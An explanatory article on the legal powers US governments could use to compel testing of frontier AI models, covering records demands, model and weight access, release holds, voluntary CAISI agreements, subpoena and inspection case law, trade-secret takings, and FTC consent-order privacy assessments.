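# Legal authorities governments can use to compel AI model testing

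## What it means to compel testing of an AI model

Testing an AI model means running it on chosen tasks and recording what it can do, what it refuses to do and how it fails. Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, routinely do this before a release. Governments want the results too, because a model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon endangers people who don't use it. But most governments have no statute requiring developers to let officials test a model before release. Officials who want more than a company offers must use powers that legislatures created for other purposes, such as defence production, export control, consumer protection, government contracting and the supervision of particular industries. Most attempts so far have been in the United States.

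The developer starts with nearly all the advantages because it holds the model and the test results, and employs most of the people who know how to interpret them. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) observes that AI companies increasingly understand their models weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against misuse. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Carmakers are in a weaker position because the US road-safety regulator crash-tests cars itself and publishes the data. The regulator can get a car that is on sale, whereas an unreleased model exists only where its developer keeps it.

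### Five demands

A government that wants a model "tested" may mean any of several things. The mildest is a records demand, which legally requires a company to hand over documents or test results that already exist. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 led to one. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, the Commerce Department was to require developers to report how they trained their models, who held the model weights and what red-teaming had found. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things. The duty was only to report results, so a company that had never checked its model for a particular danger had nothing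 to report about it. Ball and Frazier nonetheless describe the order as requiring testing.

A test order obliges a developer to run, or pay for, tests it has not run. In June 2026, members of Congress published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An ordinary subpoena is a poor fit because it collects existing evidence. A test order makes a company produce new evidence at its own expense, so the agency needs a power to impose continuing duties.

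Model access lets officials or their evaluators query a model that stays on the developer's servers, so they can ask questions that the company did not think of or preferred not to ask. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often gets access before launch, spent five months building a simulated company network for models to attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, running without the usual safeguards against helping attackers, broke through, one of them in just over five hours. AISI could not have learned this from OpenAI's records, because the test was AISI's own. The nearest traditional power is inspection, but model access is more like operating a factory's machinery than reading its books.

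Weight access goes further, since the developer hands over the weights or lets officials inspect them directly. For example, a government could order a developer to install a copy of an unreleased model on a classified government network. Evaluators could then retrain the model to remove its refusals, or study its internal workings, without the company watching. They would also hold the company's most valuable secret, and nobody can recall weights after a leak. A legal power to demand weights therefore has to cover copying property as well as gathering information. For weights, Executive Order 14110 required developers only to report who possessed them and how they were protected, not to hand them over.

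The last demand is a release hold, a requirement or request not to release a model until the government has reviewed it. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would combine a hold with two of the milder demands. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible extension of 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A binding hold of this kind is effectively a licensing system, and it requires legal authority to forbid a product, which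 is much rarer in American law than authority to request information about one. A company that cannot launch without approval also has good reason to give reviewers whatever else they ask for.

None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what form any AI legislation would take.

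### What companies already give voluntarily

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. CAISI is an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 but kept the agreements and evaluations, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the relevant documents call it CAISI.

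CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and according to MeriTalk it later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said the agreements then covered every major American frontier developer, although Meta was not included.

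The fullest official account of what evaluators receive is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026. Developers let the government evaluate models both before and after public release, and frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions make the tests much more informative, because a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will also refuse the evaluator, who then learns how well it refuses but little about what it knows. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. NIST did not say who holds the weights during such tests, so evaluators may have only model access or something closer to weight access. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST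 gave no breakdown by company, and the total does not show whether officials saw every important model or how long they had with each.

A company that declines federal testing breaks no law and can release its model on schedule. If CAISI finds a problem in a model it did receive, NIST refers only to "voluntary product improvements". Ball and Frazier point to two reasons companies might still take part. A developer that skipped testing would face bad headlines if a wave of cyberattacks followed, and developers want to avoid a mandatory system. They thought companies might accept a window of two or three weeks before general release. These incentives are weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects bad results.

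The office doing the testing is also fragile, with no permanent basis in statute. In April 2026 it lost a new director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, within days of his arrival, and his successor resigned after a few months. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, put the office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings to suit the industry; others thought that being closer to the president might bring the office more money. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had also declined to produce key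 documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how well the voluntary system works.

### Where an agency gets its power

An American agency needs authority from Congress to order a private company to do something. In the usual process, Congress passes a statute that gives a power to the president or to an agency. A president who receives the power passes it to an agency, normally by executive order. The agency then uses it by issuing either a rule, which binds everyone in a category, or an order to a particular company.

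The reporting demand of 2023 relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defence. In that section, Congress authorised the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". An earlier executive order, number 13603, had delegated that power to the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14110 instructed Commerce to use this existing power and added no new power over companies. When President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, the instruction ended but section 705 remained law.

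Tracing a demand back to its legal authority often shows where the demand is weak. Ball and Frazier accept that the Defense Production Act lets officials gather information from firms, including by inspecting their "books, records and properties", but conclude that compelled disclosure of a model fits none of its provisions neatly. The Institute for Law and AI's earlier survey called the public arguments against the 2023 reporting duty legally dubious, though it considered the lack of an end date unusual. These judgements are compatible because the survey assessed a demand for records, while Ball and Frazier assessed a demand for the model itself. CAISI works through agreements because Congress has given it no power over developers.

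The same reasoning explains why Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI security, allows but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model.

### How courts check an agency

A company that objects to an agency's demand can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The court can set the action aside if the agency lacked the authority it claimed, didn't follow the required procedure, or didn't give a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. Most binding rules must go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to the important ones before the rule takes effect. This often takes a year or more. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the litigation risks facing AI regulation, warns that this may be too slow for a technology that changes so quickly.

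Agencies have had a harder time establishing their authority since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision overruled *Chevron*, a forty-year-old precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The dispute in *Loper Bright* was similar to the problem of AI testing. Fisheries officials had required herring boats to pay for onboard observers who monitored the catch. Congress had allowed officials to put observers on the boats but had not specified who should pay in that fishery. If an agency similarly read a general power to gather information as a power to make developers pay for new tests, it could no longer count on a judge to defer to that reading. The agency may still have some discretion where Congress explicitly granted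 it, as in parts of the Defense Production Act, because *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect such grants while enforcing their limits.

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. Under this rule, which the Supreme Court applied against the Environmental Protection Agency in 2022, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not a vague phrase in an old statute. Mark and Scher conclude that, because of this doctrine and other parts of administrative law, Congress would have to pass a new statute before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. Their argument concerns approval, the most intrusive of the five demands. A court could well treat a request for existing test results from a handful of companies as routine, because it is a much smaller claim of power.

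Judicial review also has gaps. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not cover the president's own acts, so a challenger has to sue the agency that carries them out. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the APA's review provisions, so a company challenging an export order has narrower arguments, mainly that the order violates the Constitution or falls entirely outside the statute. And a company that delays a launch after a phone call from an official may have no final agency action to challenge in court.

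### A forecast from 2024

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law and AI paper that predates most of these developments, examines whether the government could build a complete oversight system without new legislation. Such a system would track and license both the hardware for frontier models and their creation, and license their dissemination. The Institute concluded that existing powers were not enough, and ranked eleven groups of them by usefulness. Five seemed particularly promising for providing part of this oversight: the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission. The lower-ranked groups included the Atomic Energy Act, the review of foreign investment, and copyright and antitrust law.

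Not everyone would keep that order. Ball and Frazier, writing two years later, dismissed the emergency economic powers statute in one sentence because courts would probably not accept such a stretched reading. The survey did not predict whether such legal challenges would succeed, because that would depend too much on how an agency used the power. It estimated only how likely the government was to use each power. It deliberately covered a wide range, including some powers that, by its estimate, officials would probably never use.

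The survey's question was also broader than testing. A government that cannot license every frontier model may still be able to obtain one company's test results, or an evaluator's access to one model, so the survey's "no" leaves open whether a government can make most of the five demands. Its estimates of which powers officials were likely to use also relied partly on how presidents had behaved until then. For example, the survey called it unlikely that officials would use the Defense Production Act's power over contracts and supplies to restrain AI development, because recent administrations had hesitated to use that power in full. That prediction was reasonable in 2024, but it predates the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 and the export order against the same company that June.

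## Court rules on subpoenas, inspections and trade secrets, 1946 to 2021

Whichever statute an agency relies on, the Constitution limits how it can get information from a company. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court developed the rules for businesses in cases about newspaper payrolls, salt prices, junkyards and raisins, so applying them to an AI model takes some inference.

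Suppose an agency believes that an unreleased model can plan attacks on power grids. It demands the logs of the developer's own tests, then a week in which its staff can query the model, and finally a copy of the weights. The law is much clearer about the demand for logs than about the other two demands.

### Subpoenas for existing records

The Supreme Court set the basic rule in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). A federal wage official had subpoenaed two newspaper publishers for payroll records and documents about their interstate business. The publishers argued that he first had to prove that the wage law covered them. The Court disagreed, because finding out whether a law applies is part of investigating. He also didn't need a pending charge or probable cause, the evidence of wrongdoing that police need for a search warrant. He needed only an investigation that Congress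 had authorised and a subpoena that described relevant records and asked for no more than the inquiry needed.

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950) restated the test in three parts: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with no evidence of a violation, had ordered two salt companies to show in detail that they were still obeying an earlier order about their pricing and marketing. The Court said that even "official curiosity" was reason enough, since agencies may check that companies follow the law. The FTC had never used its reporting power in this way before, but the Court held that an agency doesn't lose a power by not using it. A developer therefore cannot defeat a demand merely by showing that nobody has applied the statute to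 AI before, though long disuse may still lead a judge to examine more closely whether the power exists.

Most of the argument over the test logs would be about the agency's authority. An agency that polices false advertising could ask for logs showing whether a developer's safety claims were true, but it would find it harder to explain an interest in power grids. Relevance is easy to show if the logs cover the suspected ability, and the agency can avoid vagueness by naming the model, the dates and the type of test. Courts have accepted fairly broad demands. In one early case that *Oklahoma Press* cites, a company had to produce copies of all its letters, telegrams and account books for fifteen months. But in 1924 the Supreme Court refused the FTC unlimited access to tobacco companies' papers. In *United States v. Bausch & Lomb Optical Co.* (1944), it also rejected a term in a court decree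 as too indefinite to enforce. The term required reports on any matter in the judgment whenever the Justice Department asked.

A company that objects should first ask the agency to narrow its demand. The salt companies never did this, so the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the order was too burdensome. If the company still refuses, the agency normally has to ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the judge. Judges can also place conditions on enforcement. In *Civil Aeronautics Board v. Hermann* (1957), the Supreme Court reinstated an order that enforced an agency's demand for documents while limiting the disruption to the business.

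A company that resists an order can delay compliance for years. The FTC sent its order to the salt companies in September 1947, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 1950. Few disputes reach the Supreme Court, but a delay of a few months could give a developer time to release the model.

### Whether weights are a document

Developers store weights as computer files, which modern rules on evidence generally cover. The federal rules for civil lawsuits, for example, include data stored in any medium. Software companies in litigation often have to show their source code to the other side's experts, under strict conditions. A statute that lets an agency demand electronic data probably covers weights.

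Older statutes that mention only books, papers or "tangible things" leave more room for dispute over whether they cover model weights. Courts disagreed about similar words in the cases against Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who copied trading software from Goldman Sachs. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the code was intangible and so did not count as stolen "goods" under a federal law. In 2018 New York's highest court held that he had made a "tangible" reproduction under a state law, because the copy occupied physical space on a hard drive. Both were criminal theft cases, so they offer only an analogy, but they suggest that a statute's exact wording could decide whether an agency can demand a model's weights.

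A developer could cite *Morton Salt* to argue against handing over model weights. One of the companies in the case warned that an FTC win would let the agency require carmakers to file reports "which include filing automobiles". The Supreme Court replied that the agency's power would stop considerably short of this. Weights resemble the car more than a report about the car, since they make the product work. But the Court was interpreting the word "reports", and a subpoena for data would rest on different wording.

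Even where the law's wording covers model weights, a judge could find a demand for them excessive. An agency might be able to learn from logs or supervised queries whether a model can attack a power grid. The developer would therefore benefit from offering query access before the case reaches court. The agency would then have to explain what it could learn only from the weights, such as how the model behaves after retraining. Neither *Oklahoma Press* nor *Morton Salt* settles how a judge should weigh that explanation against the risk of a leak.

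### Making a company do new work

If the developer never tested its model on power grids, a subpoena for documents will produce no results from such tests. A statute that authorises an agency to demand reports goes somewhat further. In *Morton Salt*, the FTC could require companies to write a "complete statement" of their prices and terms of sale. But the companies were reporting facts about their own business. Running an experiment to discover a fact nobody yet knows is a larger duty, and the Court did not say that a power to require reports includes it.

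Query access also requires work from the developer, who has to open accounts, keep the model running and perhaps supply a version without its usual refusals. The best-known fight over compelled technical work was between Apple and the FBI in 2016. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated guesses at the passcode. Apple refused, and estimated that the work would take six to ten employees between two and four weeks.

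The San Bernardino order against Apple relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their existing powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how burdensome the help was and whether the FBI could manage without it. The telephone company already used such recording devices in its own business, while Apple would have had to create software it considered dangerous. Another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, refused a similar request in a drug case. The government dropped the San Bernardino case after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the Act allowed the order.

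If an agency already had a valid court order to query a model, a judge might use the All Writs Act to make the developer provide a login, which would be fairly close to the telephone company's help. Making the developer retrain the model to remove its refusals would be closer to what Apple resisted. Both comparisons are inferences. The Act would not help an agency that has no court order, because it only supports powers that a court already has.

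### Inspections and warrants

The agency might instead describe its week of queries as an inspection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace-safety inspector asked to see the area where employees worked at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused because the inspector had no warrant. A federal statute allowed such inspections without one, but the Supreme Court held that this provision violated the Fourth Amendment.

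The ruling gives businesses limited protection, because an inspector can get a warrant without evidence that a particular business has broken the law. The agency only has to show that it chose the business under reasonable standards, such as a neutral inspection plan. The inspector can also apply for the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

*Barlow's* also explains why release matters. An inspector may look at anything the public can see, so officials can test a released model by using it as other customers do. An unreleased model is more like the employees' area of Barlow's business. To query it without consent, the agency would need a statute that authorises the inspection and, in most cases, a warrant. The items covered by the workplace-safety statute included "machines, apparatus, devices, equipment". A court could read similar words to include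 an AI model, but it would then have to decide whether inspecting a machine includes operating it for a week.

Some industries have weaker protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court approved a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts, which state law allowed. The Court reasoned that the owner of a business in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy. It set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without warrants must be necessary to the regulation, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

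The exception for closely regulated industries depends mainly on how thoroughly the government regulates an industry, and American AI developers need no federal licence to build a model and face no regular federal inspections. CAISI's tests are voluntary. No statute tells developers when inspectors will come or what they may examine, so *Burger*'s third condition is not met. The industry's youth would not by itself rule out the exception. In *Burger*, the Court quoted an earlier decision that it would be absurd if new industries with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, could never face inspections without warrants just because their regulation was recent. Frontier models may pose risks on a similar scale.

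The second condition is also a problem. Junkyard inspections had to be unannounced because stolen parts move quickly, whereas CAISI schedules its tests with developers. An agency could reply that a developer with advance notice might present a weaker model, but it would need to show that a warrant couldn't prevent this.

The Supreme Court made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles had allowed police to inspect hotels' guest registers on demand and to arrest owners who refused. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It found that hotels did not pose a comparable risk and that most of the rules for hotels also applied to many other businesses. An AI company could likewise argue that most of the rules it follows apply to many other businesses, but it would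 have more trouble arguing that it does not pose a comparable risk. State agencies in New York face a further obstacle, because the state's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

*Patel* also requires that a business be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it is punished for refusing an inspection. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, notes that the ruling was decided by five votes to four and covers most government inspection programmes. An agency therefore could not demand query access from an AI developer on the spot and fine the company for hesitating. The Supreme Court made clear that the decision did not affect record-keeping duties, so Congress could require developers to keep test logs, which an agency could then collect by subpoena.

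### Trade secrets as property

Property law may protect a model's weights better than free-speech law does. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, because the weights are a file of numbers that instructs a computer and communicates little to people. But a company can own its weights as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that it keeps confidential.

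The main trade secrets case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that whether the government had taken that property depended on what it had promised. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the EPA published those data, or used them to assess a competitor's product, it would have to pay. From 1978 the law explicitly allowed some disclosure, and a company that submitted data under those terms had accepted them in return for permission to sell. Even where a taking occurred, Monsanto could normally only claim money afterwards, not stop the EPA.

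Massachusetts tried to extend this reasoning to tobacco by requiring cigarette makers to list the ingredients of each brand and allowing officials to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked these requirements as an unconstitutional taking, reasoning that the companies had not given up trade-secret protection for their recipes merely by selling cigarettes in the state.

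The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal price-support programme had required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one year. The Court held that the government must pay for goods it physically takes, and that the right to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which it could demand part of the crop in return. An agency would therefore struggle to argue that a developer owes it a copy of a model's weights in exchange for access to the American market.

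Copying weights, unlike collecting raisins, leaves the developer with the original, so a court would more likely follow *Monsanto* than *Horne* and ask what happened to the secret. *Horne* would apply fairly directly if agents removed the only servers that held the model. An agency that tested a copy on an isolated computer and then deleted it would have a good argument that the weights kept their value. That argument would be weaker if officials used the model for their own work without buying a licence, and weaker still if they passed it to a competitor. These distinctions follow from *Monsanto*, but that case concerned data about a product, whereas weights are most of the product itself.

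Test logs raise the same issue on a smaller scale. They may reveal training methods or weaknesses, but giving them to an agency in confidence does not destroy their secrecy. The closest precedent for query access is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking. It also said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally are not takings. Officials who query a model remotely do not enter anyone's land, so the government would probably not have to compensate the developer for a limited safety test, though an indefinite right to use the developer's computers would be harder to defend.

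Takings law is therefore more likely to make access to model weights expensive for the government than to prevent it. The government could owe very large compensation if officials destroyed the secrecy of a model that a company had spent billions of dollars developing.

### Confidential data in government hands

Federal law protects trade secrets after an agency receives them. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses them without legal authorisation can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read this exemption broadly, holding that it covers at least the information that a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under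 an assurance of privacy. Companies can also sue to stop an agency from releasing their data, as the Court recognised in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

These rules protect test logs better than model weights. They punish officials who disclose secrets and give companies time to object to a planned release, but they do little against a foreign intelligence service that breaks into an agency's network. Another statute or a valid regulation can also authorise officials to share the data. A developer that lost in court would probably ask the judge for practical safeguards, such as keeping the weights on its own premises and letting evaluators work on a machine with no internet connection. *Hermann* supports such a request because the Supreme Court approved terms in that case that reduced the burden on the business.

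### Seizure on the president's own authority

A president who found these procedures too slow might order officials to take the weights. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. It held that no statute authorised the seizure, and that neither his power as commander in chief nor his general executive power allowed it without one.

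Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide for later cases. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has said nothing, the outcome is uncertain and may depend on circumstances. Truman's order fell into the weakest group because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

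The Defense Production Act let the government requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers said its procedures were too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953. It is one of four titles that have lapsed, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The 1948 conscription law still lets a president take over the plant of a company that refuses certain mandatory military orders, but it does not mention copying a product for safety tests.

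Under *Youngstown*, a presidential order to hand over weights would be weak if no statute backed it, and the expiry of the requisition power would help the developer argue that Congress had withdrawn its consent. An emergency might make some judges more willing to accept the order, although Truman lost in wartime. A demand for only query access or test logs might be easier to justify as reasonable because it is less intrusive, but the president would still need legal authority to make it.

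## Federal Trade Commission orders that require recurring outside assessments, 2002 to 2026

The constitutional limits on inspections matter much less when a company has agreed to be inspected. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Twitter each had to hire outside assessors under a settlement with the FTC, although no general statute requires American technology companies to do so.

### From a general ban to a standing duty

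Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, and unfair if it causes them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The assessment requirements come from settlements, not from Section 5 itself. FTC staff draft a complaint and show it to the company, which can sign a consent order instead of fighting the case. The company usually admits no wrongdoing, but it gives up its right to appeal and takes on the specific duties in the order.

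A consent order also lets the FTC seek penalties that it generally can't seek for a first violation of section 5. A violation of an order can cost a company more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. According to *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), the government can win these penalties on the ordinary civil standard of proof and without evidence that any consumer was harmed.

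The pattern dates from two cases in 2002. A white paper from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces it to the case against Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, which had exposed the email addresses of people signed up for medication reminders. Lilly agreed to run a security programme and review it every year. Later that year, the FTC alleged that Microsoft had made false claims about the security and privacy of Passport, a service for logging in to many websites with one account. The FTC acted on those claims without knowing of any break-in. Microsoft had to have an independent professional assess its security every two years.

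| Order | What the FTC alleged | Outside assessment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | False claims about Passport | Security programme, every two years | None |
| Google, 2011 | Buzz, a social network, exposed Gmail users' contacts | Privacy programme, every two years for 20 years | None |
| Twitter, 2011 | Weak security let hackers take control of accounts | Security programme, every two years for 10 years | None |
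| Facebook, 2012 | Sharing data that it had told users they could keep private | Privacy programme, every two years for 20 years | None |
| Facebook, 2019 | Violating the 2012 order, and new deception | Privacy programme, every two years for 20 years | $5 billion |
| Twitter, 2022 | Using phone numbers and email addresses given for security to target adverts | Privacy and security programme, every two years for 20 years | $150 million |

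Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 after the FTC alleged that the company had violated its new order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

### The 2019 Facebook order, clause by clause

Facebook signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* in July 2019, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia approved it in April 2020. The court called the $5 billion penalty by far the largest the government had ever won for the FTC. The assessment duties are in a separate FTC order attached to the settlement.

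Under the programme, Facebook must assess its privacy risks in writing at least once a year, adopt safeguards against them and test whether the safeguards work. It must also review every new or modified product before launch. If the product poses a material risk, Facebook must write a report describing the data involved, the risks and the safeguards. The report must also list any other safeguards that Facebook knew about but didn't use, and explain why. Like a test order, this requirement creates evidence that might not otherwise exist.

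An outside assessor then checks the programme. Facebook chooses and pays the assessor, but an FTC official must approve the choice, and only an independent committee of its board can dismiss the assessor. Facebook must give the assessor all relevant material that isn't legally privileged. The assessor must look for gaps in the programme, judge each part separately and identify the evidence behind each finding. It must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request, even if they contain trade secrets.

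The first assessment covers 180 days and each later one covers two years. The assessor has 60 days after each period to finish, and Facebook then has ten days to send the result to the FTC. The order ends after 20 years, but the 20-year term restarts if the government files a complaint in federal court alleging a violation, unless that complaint fails.

The chief executive and the compliance officers must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. The order names Mark Zuckerberg as the person responsible for as long as he runs the company. He may rely on his own knowledge, statements from subordinates and summaries, so he doesn't have to investigate for himself, but a knowingly false certification could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

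The FTC can demand sworn reports and documents, interview employees who agree to talk, and use Facebook's products while posing as an ordinary customer. If it finds a violation, it normally refers the case to the Justice Department, which sues for penalties.

### Whether the assessments worked

Facebook's earlier assessments, under the 2012 order, missed the scandal that led to the $5 billion penalty. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million users through a personality quiz. Facebook learned of this in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK* (2018). Yet the accounting firm PwC assessed the two years to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the leak. Either PwC didn't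 know because it depended too heavily on its client for information, or it knew and its method still allowed a favourable opinion.

The method had obvious weaknesses. In its report on the previous two years, PwC (2015) described its task as checking "Management's Assertion" that the privacy programme worked against criteria specific to the company. Gray explains that Google and Facebook had both chosen this "attestation" model, in which managers make claims about their controls and the assessor looks for evidence to support them. Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. One security expert she quotes compared this kind of certification to a high jump in which the company sets its own bar.

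In another of Gray's examples, an assessor checking password security might confirm that a company has a strong password policy, while an auditor would try to create an account with a weak password. Similarly, an AI evaluator can read a developer's policy against helping hackers, or ask the model for help with hacking.

PwC (2017) reported that it had questioned staff, observed controls in operation and inspected documents. In letters to the FTC, Facebook (2015) counted 61 controls supporting nine general claims about its programme. Gray had only heavily redacted reports, so she could not judge how demanding the individual tests were. The letters show that even FTC staff had trouble finding out what PwC had covered. In June 2015 they asked Facebook to have PwC verify in detail how PwC had examined newly acquired companies. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client",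 and Facebook forwarded the reply to the FTC. The assessment excluded affiliates that operated independently, although PwC tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. FTC staff had to ask about acquired companies again after the 2017 assessment.

The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle had criticised the system in 2016. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he wrote that regulators rely on monitoring the richest companies because fines don't matter to them. By March 2019 the FTC was reviewing its light-touch approach, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). The new Facebook order addressed several of the complaints. It prohibits the assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions and explicitly covers WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014.

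The first assessment under the new rules was more critical. In 2021, the consulting firm Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme (Insurance Journal, 2023). But Facebook's chief privacy officer, Protti (2021), wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that FTC oversight had already improved almost every aspect of the company's approach. Both could be true, since the programme was only months old. Protiviti's report suggests that the rewritten clauses helped, but they may not explain the whole change, because a different firm was assessing a different programme.

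In May 2023 the FTC used Protiviti's findings to propose tightening the order. According to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*, the agency considered the deficiencies a substantial risk to the public. One proposed clause would have stopped the company, by then called Meta, from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta replied that it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme, and it later went to court to stop the proceeding.

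### *LabMD* and the orders written after it

The case of LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia, did more to change the wording of these orders than any case involving a large technology company. A LabMD employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with information on about 9,300 patients. LabMD refused to settle, so the FTC held its own trial-like proceeding and ordered the company to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme. On 6 June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in *LabMD v. FTC*.

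The court assumed that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice and objected only to the remedy, as the National Law Review noted. The order required the company to overhaul its security to meet what the court called an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", but didn't prohibit any specific practice. To punish LabMD for contempt, the FTC would have needed clear and convincing evidence of a violation. The court thought such a vague standard made this impossible, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018). A judge might also have ended up supervising the company's security one disputed measure at a time.

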